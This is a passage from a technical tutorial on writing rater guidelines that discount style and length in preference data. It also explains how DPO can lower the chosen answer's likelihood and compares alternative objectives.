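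Worked examples show raters a pair with its correct verdict. Raters have to work out which difference decided the verdict and look for it in new pairs, a credit assignment problem much like the model's. If the winning answer is usually the longer one, they may conclude that they should favor longer answers.

### The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines

The guidelines that Wang and colleagues printed for *HelpSteer2-Preference* use all of these forms except the plain request. They rank four criteria, and trade-offs should favor the higher one:

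1. **Instruction following:** doing everything the prompt asks, including any format it specifies.
2. **Correctness:** being accurate and complete, pushing back on false premises, and expressing uncertainty when a question has no definite answer.
3. **Formatting:** being better formatted, even when the prompt didn't ask for a format.
4. **Clarity:** being easier to understand or better written, with a penalty for needless verbosity and irrelevant extras.

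These rules give the right label for the Great Wall pair. Raters should search the internet when unsure of a fact, and choose "much better" if only one answer is correct. Answer A's headings can't make up for its error, because formatting ranks below correctness.

The outcome is different if both answers are true. Suppose the first is a plain sentence denying that the Wall is visible, and the second makes the same denial under a heading, with bold type and some padding. The formatting criterion favors the second, and it ranks above clarity, which includes the penalty for padding. The rule to prefer the shorter answer doesn't help the first either, because it applies only when the two are otherwise tied. A rater could object that a one-sentence answer doesn't need a heading, since the guidelines define good formatting as whatever is appropriate for the response, but they don't specify when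 formatting becomes excessive.

The rules for rating the strength of a preference can give style even more influence. A minor difference in formatting or clarity should earn "slightly better", and a clear one "better". Major differences in readability and formatting earn "much better", the same rating as a correct answer against an incorrect one. For their best reward model, Wang and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A pair labeled "much better" for its formatting therefore has the same weight in training as one in which the rejected answer is incorrect.

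The paper prints four worked examples from a larger set. In the "slightly better" example, both answers explain photosynthesis correctly. The winner is about twice as long and uses numbered points and bullets, and the reasons given for preferring it are its "style and formatting" and its additional facts. In the "better" example, on renewable energy, the winner has 50 words and the loser 43, and the reason is again additional information. In the "much better" example, the shorter answer wins because it follows an instruction to use lower-case letters, while the longer one ignores the instruction and gets facts about respiration wrong. In the last example, both answers are wrong, so neither wins. None of the four shows an answer losing because of padding, or a tie going to the shorter answer.

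Wang and colleagues describe their guidance as focusing annotators on the "substance" of responses. That description fits the top two criteria, but style still counts under the guidelines as a whole, ranked below substance. This is reasonable for a team that wants readable answers. A collector who wants labels unaffected by style would have to rewrite the formatting rules and replace some of the examples.

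### How other guidelines treat style

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, prints an excerpt from its instructions for the final evaluation of model outputs. The excerpt gives not being "overly long or rambling" as an example of helpful behavior. Under these instructions, truthfulness and harmlessness usually outrank helpfulness, but raters should prefer a much more helpful output if it is only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task isn't high-stakes. In the Great Wall pair, a rater who thought the myth trivial might use this exception to choose A.

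*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) revised the 2024 guidelines. It made formatting part of clarity instead of a separately ranked criterion. Raters score verbosity on its own five-point scale, but this score should usually not directly affect their preference. Instead, they penalize irrelevant detail under clarity and missing information under correctness.

That separation is useful, but the new top criterion is overall helpfulness, which takes all the other scales into account. A rater who likes headings can therefore still reward them under the top criterion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns about such abstract terms, because raters who share the same values may still disagree about what "helpful" means.

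The guidelines by Lv and colleagues come closest to telling raters to discount tone and length. Lv and colleagues explicitly warned their 16 annotators, who compared long research reports, against length bias and "surface formatting bias". The table compares these guidelines with the two sets of HelpSteer guidelines.

| | *HelpSteer2-Preference* | *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Lv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
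| Length | Penalize needless verbosity under the lowest criterion | Usually no direct effect; penalize irrelevant detail under clarity | Longer isn't automatically better; count padding against the report |
| Formatting | Prefer better formatting | Prefer formatting that makes the answer more readable | Count it only if it improves coherence or serves the request |
| Warmth | No rule | No rule | No rule |
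| Confidence | Prefer expressed uncertainty if there is no definite answer | Generally prefer the answer that addresses uncertainty | Count "hedging without substance" against the report |
| Equal answers | Slightly prefer the shorter | Slightly prefer the shorter, though another rule allows any preference based on length | Choose one anyway |

None of the three tells raters to discount a friendly tone, which can strongly predict preference, as in MultiPref. The rules on confidence cover doubt that an answer expresses or leaves out, but not emphatic wording that makes a claim sound more certain without changing it. Under Lv and colleagues' formatting rule, a rater who likes bullet points can still justify favoring them by saying that they make a report more coherent.

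### A model instruction

A collector could give raters the following instruction for the Great Wall pair and others like it:

1. List what each answer claims, advises or does. Look up any claim you aren't sure of, and any claim the user already believes.
2. Choose the answer that gets the user's main question right. If both do, choose the one with less serious errors or omissions. Count any format or tone the user asked for.
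3. Otherwise, give no weight to length, layout, friendliness or emphatic wording. Extra information counts only if it is correct and helps answer the question.
4. Treat words such as "probably" as part of the claim. They are right where the facts are in doubt and wrong where they aren't.
5. If the answers match in substance, mark "same substance". If you can't establish which is better, mark "unsure". Don't use style to decide.
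6. Write one sentence naming the claim, omission or request that decided your choice.

In one practice item, a user believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. One answer is "What a fun thing to be curious about! The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon." The other answer omits the first sentence. The correct verdict is "same substance", because that sentence adds no claim.

The fact check comes first because some raters will believe the myth themselves. They have to look up the user's belief even if they feel sure of it, because they are least likely to question widely shared errors.

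The rule about the main question stops raters from simply counting errors. HelpSteer3-Preference illustrates it with a question about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. An answer with the right winner but the wrong date and city should beat one that gets only the winner wrong.

Naming the style features saves raters from deciding what "style" means. The collector should adapt the list to the features found to be linked to the label in a pilot. The sentence about extra information ensures that raters still give credit for completeness. If A had correctly explained that the Wall is too narrow to see, it should beat B's bare denial, even though it is longer.

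The instruction doesn't penalize padding, because raters would then prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. Collectors who also want to train for brevity can record verbosity on a separate scale, as *HelpSteer2* (2024) did, and keep it out of the preference label. The instruction includes the rule about "probably" because raters told to ignore a confident tone might also ignore real differences in certainty.

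The tie rule goes against the practice of Lv and colleagues and the HelpSteer teams, who made raters choose. In pilot studies, Lv and colleagues found that allowing ties made borderline pairs the noisiest part of the data. They relied on a majority of at least three raters to settle close cases, but a majority vote doesn't correct for a taste in style that the raters share.

Forced choices between similar answers may not contain much information. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 cases. "Slightly better" verdicts were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models. The collector should leave "same substance" and "unsure" pairs out of the training data, but record how often each rater uses each option. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine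 Preferences* recommends an "unsure" option for the same reason, and notes that frequent use may mean the criteria are unclear.

Reviewers can check the rater's written reason. "A says the Wall is visible, and it isn't" is acceptable. If the reason is "B is more concise", the reviewer should return the pair, because the rater has either decided based on style or failed to name the real difference.

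The practice item teaches the tie rule, but raters need other calibration pairs as well. The collector can make three kinds:

| Pair | Correct verdict | Who would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, long and false against curt and true | The curt answer | Raters who favor warmth or length |
| Warm, long and true against curt and false | The long answer | Raters who penalize warmth or length |
| Warm and true against curt and true, with the same claims | Same substance | Raters who use style to break ties |

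A rater who always picks the shorter answer would judge the original Great Wall pair correctly, so the reversed pair is also needed. Most calibration pairs should use other topics, because raters will soon remember the answer about the Wall.

Lv and colleagues admitted annotators who agreed with at least 80% of the reference labels on 20 practice pairs. They also mixed pairs with known labels into later batches, at a rate of 5%, to catch annotators whose accuracy had slipped. A collector can copy both checks but should score each kind of pair separately. If only four of the 20 practice pairs had the same substance, an annotator could get all four wrong and still reach 80%.

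## How far raters follow such instructions

An instruction to discount style works only if raters choose differently because of it. To test this, a collector can randomly split raters into two equal groups that judge the same pairs, using guidelines that are identical except that only one group's include the instruction. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups' choices beyond sampling error comes from the instruction.

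Style-only pairs are again the clearest test. In the earlier table, halving the weight on style lowered the attractive answer's share of wins on these pairs from 82% to 68%. About 150 independent judgments per group are usually enough to detect a drop of that size. Several judgments by one rater aren't independent, so it is better to have many raters judge a few pairs each than a few raters judge many. The test should also include pairs in which the attractive answer is better in substance, to catch raters who overcorrect.

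None of the studies below ran this experiment. Some gave raters guidelines but had no comparison group without them. Others measured how style affects raters who hadn't been told to discount it. This indirect evidence can show which effects of style an instruction has to counter and where it is likely to fail, but not how much it reduces those effects.

### The reasons raters write down

Wang and colleagues make the most direct claim of success, based on the reasons annotators wrote for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They took one written reason for each of 6,618 pairs and had a language model, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, answer yes or no to whether it discussed each of 24 factors. The list of factors came from Sharma and colleagues' work on sycophancy. The team then sorted the factors into three groups:

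| Group | Factors | Share of written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Stylistic | Ten, including friendly, polite, engaging and authoritative | 5.9% |
| Sycophantic | Matching the user's writing style, and agreeing with the user's stated or implied beliefs | 1.4% |
| Close to the HelpSteer criteria | Eleven, including informative, truthful, relevant, well written, concise and structured | 90.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their guidance to focus on substance seems to have been effective.

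Much of that result depends on the grouping. The last group includes good writing (mentioned in 38.0% of the reasons), conciseness (19.7%) and structure (13.5%), which are all at least partly style. Between 38% and 71% of the reasons mention at least one of the three, depending on how much they overlap. Annotators seem to have kept to the guidelines' criteria, but those include formatting and clarity.

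The shares also measure how often annotators mentioned a factor, not how much it influenced their choices. An annotator who wrote that a friendly tone couldn't make up for an error would count as discussing friendliness. Wang and colleagues contrast their low shares with earlier findings that such factors substantially affect judgments, but the earlier work measured effects on choices. There was also no comparison group working without the guidelines, so we can't tell whether annotators would have mentioned friendliness more often without them. Each reason came from an annotator who had agreed with the pair's final verdict, so the sample leaves out those who disagreed, including some whose reasons would have been among the most useful.

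A more basic problem is that people may not know why they chose an answer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reviews the psychology research on this. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have limited access to the causes of their judgments and explain them with theories about what plausibly mattered. In a 2005 experiment, people even explained choices they hadn't made. Rating guidelines offer annotators a ready theory of what should matter, so an annotator who was won over by answer A's friendly opening could sincerely write that A was "more informative".

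Written reasons help reviewers catch errors, but they are poor evidence that a rater ignored tone. To check this, the collector has to compare the rater's choices with the measured style of the answers.

### What people reward when nobody mentions length

Chen, Zheng and Zhu made such a comparison with PRISM, one of the datasets in which longer answers tend to win. Their working paper covers 29,347 answers by 21 models, rated by 1,396 people in late 2023. Participants first stated how important qualities such as factuality, helpfulness and safety were to them. They then had a median of six conversations. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

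The survey had no question about length, and participants were not told to discount it. Chen and colleagues compared each participant's ratings of answers to the same prompt, adjusting for which model wrote the answer, where it appeared on the screen and the other features measured. The table shows how much the rating changed when a feature increased by one standard deviation, a typical difference between answers to the same prompt.

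| Feature | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Freedom from defects such as cut-off text | +1.58 |
| Phrases expressing caution | +0.05 |

For comparison, a participant's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation were typically 52 points apart. Length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature, but it was far from determining them alone.

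The 5.56 points, like the earlier win rates for verbosity, are not an estimate of b, because the analysis adjusted for information only crudely, by counting numbers and capitalized words. In later turns, when participants compared two answers by the same model, the figure for length fell to 1.84 points. For these otherwise similar answers, all twelve measured features together predicted the preferred one only 54.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

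A collector who writes "focus on substance" hopes that raters who accept this priority will act on it. PRISM gives mixed evidence on whether people act even on their own priorities. Participants who put factuality first gave higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as factual, and the same held on average for the other qualities. But participants' priorities didn't reliably predict how they responded to text features meant to represent those qualities. How they weighted the seven qualities also had no detectable relation to how much they rewarded length.

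Participants' comments about length were more informative. In open comments on the conversations, 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% asked for longer ones. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. By the paper's estimate, someone who did so in half of their other conversations gave it about 3 points less weight than someone who never did, a difference of more than half the average weight. A weaker association remained when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations.

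This is the most encouraging result for discount instructions, because some people's ratings matched what they said about length. But these people wanted shorter answers, while a discount instruction asks raters to set aside a preference they may still have, which is probably harder. The result also has weak points, since the software that searched the comments found only about a fifth of the requests, and requests made in a given conversation had no detectable relation to the weight on length in that conversation. Still, it is a reason for guidelines to name length instead of asking raters to focus on substance in general.

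PRISM also helps to interpret the written reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference. After each conversation, participants rated how much each quality had mattered in choosing their favorite answer. These ratings closely followed how well they thought the answer did on that quality, but had almost no relation to measured differences in length. Yet participants perceived longer answers as somewhat more factual. Length can thus influence a choice by making an answer seem more factual, and a rater can truthfully give that impression as the reason without mentioning length.

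Some participants rewarded length much more than others. If their weights followed a normal distribution with the spread Chen and colleagues estimate, about one participant in eleven would give length no weight or prefer shorter answers. A study that wanted to recruit only raters who give length no weight couldn't identify them from a few ordinary ratings. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02 across all features. Calibration pairs made to differ only in length should be more efficient, because no other differences between the answers obscure the rater's preference, but a rater could still get three such pairs right by chance.

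### Asking only whether an answer is correct

If raters have trouble setting style aside while judging overall quality, a collector might ask them a narrower question, such as whether the answer contains a factual error. Raters then don't have to weigh accuracy against readability, but style can still affect whether they notice an error.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this with crowd workers from Prolific. They had five language models write answers in a normal, cautious or assertive tone, and in simple or complex language. Workers then marked which kinds of error each answer contained, with instructions to check facts with Wikipedia or Google and to judge each kind of error separately. The researchers annotated 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding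 answers where the model refused the request.

| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |

The researchers found the most errors in assertive answers, where crowd workers found the fewest. Crowd workers missed errors in every tone but came much closer to the researchers' rate on cautious answers. Inconsistencies with the user's request followed the same pattern. Whether the language was simple or complex made little difference to how many factual errors crowd workers reported, so not every feature of style causes this problem.

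The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. If the researchers spread their 300 examples evenly over the five styles, each rate comes from about 60 answers and could be off by around ten points. They also knew what they were testing, and they caution that their annotations aren't strictly unbiased. The tone instruction changed substance too, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. But the largest and smallest gaps differ by about 17 points, somewhat more than sampling error would readily explain.

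The workers may have missed so much partly because they had little time. They received £0.60 per pair, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time, they had to read both answers, look for several kinds of error and check the facts. One search is enough to check the Great Wall claim, but a product description or a list of instructions can contain a dozen claims. Many workers probably looked up only what seemed doubtful, and an assertive tone makes a claim seem less doubtful. Raters who are told to check facts therefore need enough paid time to do so, and their instructions should specify which claims to look up even when they sound right.

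#### An instruction that raters failed to follow

The same study tests more closely whether raters can judge criteria separately. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant, but its facts may still be correct. The instructions covered almost exactly this case. Under them, a response with correct but irrelevant information should lose marks for relevance and still pass on factuality.

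Workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers quickly formed an overall impression and let it influence the separate judgments. Psychologists call this a halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920. In the Great Wall pair, answer A's warmth could make its false claim seem more credible, even to a rater who never consciously gives credit for warmth.

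This is the clearest failure to follow an instruction in any of these studies, though it concerns relevance and accuracy, not tone or length. The study had no group without the instruction, so the instruction may have reduced the halo effect without removing it. Hosking and colleagues think that giving a knowledgeable group of annotators precise instructions, several examples and training could partly solve the problem, but they didn't test this.

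The researchers compared overall scores from two groups of workers. One group rated each answer's quality using whatever criteria they found important. The other group checked the same answers against the list of errors before rating them. In almost every case, the second group's scores correlated more strongly with the errors, which the researchers interpret as a priming effect.

That would support having raters list each answer's claims before choosing, but the error marks also came from the second group. A person's judgments tend to agree with each other more than with a stranger's, so the correlation could have been higher even if the list had no effect. The paper also doesn't state whether workers were assigned to groups at random. A fairer test would use random assignment and compare both groups' scores with errors identified by someone else.

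#### Longer explanations and unwarranted confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave participants an even narrower task, which was to read a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and estimate the probability that the answer was correct. In the experiment that varied the explanations, 179 people each judged 40 questions. A model wrote each explanation in a long version, a short version and a version that only stated the answer and how sure the model was. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34.

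People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with none. The evidence for the difference between long and short explanations was strong, as the data were 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it didn't (a Bayes factor of 25).

The extra text didn't help people recognize correct answers. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for explanations without any reasoning, and the analysis favored no real difference between them. In a separate experiment, people reached only about 0.6 even with the models' default explanations.

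The long versions contained reasons, but these didn't help people tell which answers were correct. Trusting a well-argued answer more is sensible if good arguments tend to accompany correct answers. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to evaluate the arguments. On the multiple-choice questions, their own answers after seeing the model's were about as accurate as the model's. On the short-answer questions, the researchers told them not to look anything up. This left them with little to go on except how the text sounded.

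Telling raters who don't know the subject to ignore length doesn't help them judge the content, and they might rely more on tone or vocabulary instead. Raters who can assess the content are in a better position. The clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study rarely chose an answer that they had scored as less accurate, although style may have influenced those scores too. Collectors should therefore give raters sources or recruit people who know the subject before expecting much from instructions to ignore style.

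Steyvers and colleagues also found that people's confidence was lower when the explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the ratings in which this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than they had with default explanations. Raters who ignored all confident or hesitant wording would lose this information. This supports the rule to treat "probably" as part of the claim, provided that someone checks whether the doubt is justified.

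### Raters who don't finish reading

Raters can see an answer's length and layout before reading it, but they have to read the text to judge its substance. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how much raters read by blurring the text on the screen, so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs, and 300 people took part in total.

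Raters had instructions to read both responses carefully, but they skipped more and more words toward the end of a response, especially the one they went on to reject. On average, they skipped 21.7 words of the rejected response and 15.6 of the chosen one. They often seem to have decided before they finished reading.

The mouse tracking may have exaggerated this, because some participants complained that it slowed them down. Stopping early is also often reasonable. Once a rater has read that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the rest of answer A can't make that claim true. But a long answer can have its only serious error in the last paragraph, or leave an important warning until the end, and a rater who stops halfway will miss it even if they are willing to discount style.

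Raters also went back to the answer they eventually chose more often than to the one they rejected (38.4% of cases versus 25.4%). If a friendly or well-formatted answer makes the better first impression, a rater who goes back only to that answer is unlikely to change their mind in favor of the other.

Agreement between raters doesn't show whether they skimmed. de Langis and colleagues found that pairs of raters who agreed had read about the same share of the words as pairs who disagreed (58% and 57%). They take this to suggest that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the quality of the labels. But if several raters all miss the same error in the last paragraph, they will agree on the wrong label.

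The researchers suggest asking raters comprehension questions about the later parts of the answers. Having raters list each answer's claims before they choose, as in the model instruction above, would serve the same purpose if reviewers check that the lists include claims from the end. For long answers, the collector can also plant an error in the final paragraph of a few calibration pairs. Raters who miss the error need to read more carefully before anyone can judge how well they discount style.

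### Giving the instruction to a model

Language models used as judges also tend to favor longer answers. A plain request to ignore length, like the one in Lv and colleagues' prompt, assumes that the judge reacts to length itself. But Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that it reacts mostly to the amount of information.

In one study, a GPT-4 model from late 2023 both wrote the answers and judged them. Each test compared its normal answers with ones it had written under a special instruction. Detailed answers beat the normal ones, and concise answers lost to them. But this judge didn't reward length regardless of content. When the same answer was pasted three times in a row, the longer version won less than half the time, and answers padded with broad, unrelated details also did badly.

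When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for detailed, relevant and logical answers, however, these beat its normal answers 70.2% of the time. A judge told to ignore length could still prefer such answers because they contain more information, so anyone writing instructions for a model judge also has to specify when extra information counts.

The experiment doesn't show that the judge could tell useful information from useless information in general. Hu and colleagues measured information by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable a text is given the prompt, and a false or pointless sentence can be as unpredictable as a helpful one. Text pasted three times and unrelated details are also easy to spot. Bharadwaj and colleagues used subtler padding, and the reward models they tested chose the padded version more than half the time.

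Hu and colleagues' remedy is AdapAlpaca, a benchmark that compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length, so it doesn't rely on the judge to ignore length. In terms of the earlier formula, this reduces the style difference ds without changing the judge's weight b.

A collector who prefers to instruct the model can run the experiment from the start of this section cheaply. The same model judges every pair twice, once with the discount instruction and once without, in separate sessions so that the first verdict can't affect the second. Each pair serves as its own control, so random assignment is unnecessary. The collector should repeat both runs with the answers in reverse order, because order can affect a model's choice much more than a person's. Wang and colleagues found a difference of about 5 points between the two positions in their human data, and cite figures of 25% to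 75% for GPT-4 and Claude models as judges.

The model should judge the same kinds of pairs as human raters would, including pairs that differ only in style and pairs in which the longer answer is better. The result applies only to that model and that wording of the instructions, so the collector has to repeat the test after changing either. It can't replace a test with people, who may skip the end of an answer or run out of time to check a fact.

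## What a model learns when the style difference is removed

The two answers in a pair rarely differ in style when the pair comes from minimal edits or common-style rewrites. A reward model can't learn from such pairs to prefer a style or to ignore style. If it already favors headings when training starts, even a thousand pairs with matching layouts provide no training signal against that preference.

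### A style weight that doesn't move

Suppose a reward model scores an answer with two weights:

score = w × substance + v × style

The weight v is the model's counterpart to b, the rater's weight on style. Let dq and ds be the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one in substance and style. The loss for a pair is then −log sigmoid(w × dq + v × ds), and training changes v in proportion to:

push on v = (1 − p) × ds

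Here p = sigmoid(w × dq + v × ds) is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A positive push raises v and a negative one lowers it. If ds is 0, the push is 0 for any value of v.

The table shows three versions of a three-pair dataset. The chosen answer is better in substance by the same amount in every pair (dq = 1), and the model starts with w = 1 and v = 1.

| Dataset | ds in the three pairs | Push on v from each pair | Total |
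|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten in one style | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Originals, style unrelated to the label | 1, −1, 0 | +0.12, −0.50, 0 | −0.38 |
| Originals, chosen answer always more attractive | 1, 1, 1 | +0.12, +0.12, +0.12 | +0.36 |

The rewritten pairs still train the model on substance, because each one raises w by 0.27. Once w reaches 3, an attractive false answer scores two points less than a plain true one, where before they tied. But v is still 1, so when two answers differ only in style, the model scores the attractive one higher. A language model trained by reinforcement learning with this reward model can still raise its score by adding headings.

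A real reward model spreads its response to style over many shared parameters, so training on substance can unintentionally strengthen or weaken that response. Real edits also rarely make ds exactly 0. *TD-DPO* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write pairs that train a model not to give in to users in conversations about autism care. The chosen answers were about 27% longer than the rejected ones when the prompt asked for minimal edits, and about 50% longer when it didn't. The paper gives one length in characters and the other in tokens, probably by mistake. A small gap in the same direction in every pair still increases v, but more slowly than a large one would.

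If the collector applies the labels to the original answers, style varies again and the model can learn to give it no weight. In the second row of the table, the style weight v falls to 0, where the updates from the two pairs that differ in style cancel out. This works only if style and quality are unrelated. In the third row they are related, and v rises even though all the labels are correct.

Style-only pairs can also lower v if the collector labels them as ties. When the loss counts a tie as half a win for each answer, a style-only pair with ds = 1 pushes v down by 0.23 in the same model. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) makes tied pairs without rewriting anything. Its method, Crome, attaches two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answers the question, so their differences in substance no longer matter. Crome trains on these ties together with edits that improve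 or worsen one quality at a time. A model could still learn to treat off-topic answers as equal while rewarding style in relevant ones. *DynaCF* (2026) uses relevant answers. It applies fixed rules, mostly simple substitutions, to change surface cues in the chosen answer while preserving its main content.

### DPO rewards only the gap

Another problem with near-identical pairs is that DPO can make the chosen answer less likely. Its loss depends on the ratio of the chosen answer's growth in probability to the rejected one's. The loss can therefore fall while both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

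The table gives invented probabilities for a model that answers the Great Wall question. The chosen answer is "not visible" and the rejected one is "visible". The constant in DPO's score is 1.

| | "Not visible" (chosen) | "Visible" (rejected) | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.69 |
| Intended result | 80% | 8% | 12% | 0.18 |
| Both fall | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.18 |

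In the intended result, the chosen answer's probability might, for example, double while the rejected one's falls to two fifths of its original value. If both fall instead, to a quarter and a twentieth of their original values, the loss is the same, because the chosen answer's probability is still multiplied by a factor five times as large as the rejected one's.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the probability of the chosen answers. Several groups had already observed this, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) says DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers to zero. As *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out, the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so any probability the pair loses goes to other answers. Reward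 models avoid this problem because their scores don't have to add up to a fixed total.

### Where the lost probability goes

Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to rewordings of the chosen answer. Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse answers, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

They tested this with the one-word replies models gave when asked whether they agreed with a statement. They first gave each model ordinary training on the preferred word, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No", "Never" and "Maybe" gained.

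A simplified model shows how this can happen. A language model condenses the prompt into a list of numbers and compares it with a similar list for each word. To get a word's score, it multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. Suppose the first number stands for agreement and the second for emphasis. DPO moves the prompt's numbers in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which here is (0.5, −1). After four such steps, the prompt's numbers have gone from (−1.5, −2) to (0.5, −6):

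| Word | Its numbers | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (chosen) | (−1, 0) | 75% | 27% |
| "Never" (rejected) | (−1.5, 1) | 21% | under 0.1% |
| "Yes" | (1, 0) | 4% | 73% |

"Never" is the stronger refusal, so a model that moves away from it also moves toward agreement. The two words share most of their meaning, and the shared part cancels out when DPO subtracts one from the other.

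This example is less alarming for minimal edits that reverse a claim. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". The Great Wall pair is similar because its two answers contradict each other. An edit that changes "four planes" to "six planes" is riskier because "five planes" could become more probable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about mathematics, where only a few answers are correct and earlier studies found that DPO often makes performance worse.

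### Which pairs are at risk

How similar the two answers are seems to matter, but researchers disagree about how to measure similarity. According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), Pal and colleagues showed in 2024 that DPO can lower the chosen answer's probability, especially when the two answers are similar. They measured similarity by edit distance.

Razin and colleagues instead compare the model's internal numbers. They add up the lists that the model produces while reading the chosen answer, giving a total C, and do the same for the rejected answer, giving R. Their score, called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity), is:

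CHES = C · R − C · C

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Two identical answers score 0, and very different ones usually score below 0. A longer rejected answer can score above 0, because R then has more terms, and these products are nearly always positive in current models.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs from ordinary preference datasets. The chosen answers' probability fell more in groups with higher CHES scores and rose in groups with low scores. Edit distance didn't predict the falls, which is mildly reassuring for minimal edits because their edit distance is small by definition. However, the answers in these datasets were mostly written separately, so the test can't show what happens when two long answers differ by one word. Edits that correct an answer by shortening it may need the most care, because the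 rejected version is then longer.

The most serious failure in the paper involved safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each unsafe prompt twice, and labeled refusals as preferred over answers that complied. After DPO, its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so a reward model picked the winner. Such pairs resemble a forced choice between equally good answers more than a correction of a false claim. This is another reason to leave "same substance" pairs out of DPO training.

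Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding a loss term that trains the model directly on the chosen answers also prevented it, but raised refusals less. The filter still worked when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but the drop returned when it kept more. A collector who paid people to edit every pair can hardly discard 85% of them, so a different training objective may be the better choice.

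### Objectives for near-identical pairs

Write r for the score that DPO gives an answer, which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. DPO's loss uses only the difference between the two values of r. The following objectives also use the chosen answer's own r:

- DPO-Positive loss = −log sigmoid(r chosen − r rejected − λ × max(0, −r chosen))
- APO-zero loss = −sigmoid(r chosen) + sigmoid(r rejected)
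- APO-down loss = sigmoid(r chosen) − sigmoid(r chosen − r rejected)

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty, scaled by λ, when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was before training. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced APO-zero and APO-down, two forms of anchored preference optimization (APO). APO-zero raises the likelihood of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, while APO-down lowers both, the rejected one further.

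The table shows each loss for the invented Great Wall probabilities, with λ and the constant set to 1. Lower is better, and losses are comparable only within a row.

| Objective | Intended result | Both fall | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.18 | 0.18 | The answers differ clearly |
| DPO-Positive | 0.18 | 0.59 | The chosen answer must not become less likely |
| APO-zero | −0.38 | −0.15 | The chosen answers are better than the model's own |
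| APO-down | −0.17 | −0.63 | The model's own answers are already better than the chosen ones |

APO-down lowers the probability of the chosen answer, which the other remedies try to prevent. That makes sense if the chosen answer is merely the better of two poor ones, because a good model shouldn't imitate it. APO-down would be the wrong objective for a model that repeats the Great Wall myth.

*Rethinking DPO* argues that DPO-Positive's penalty applies only while the preferred response's probability is below its starting value, and that the method otherwise has the same problem as DPO. In the example, the penalty disappears once "not visible" is back at 40%, and nothing in the loss then specifically pushes that probability higher.

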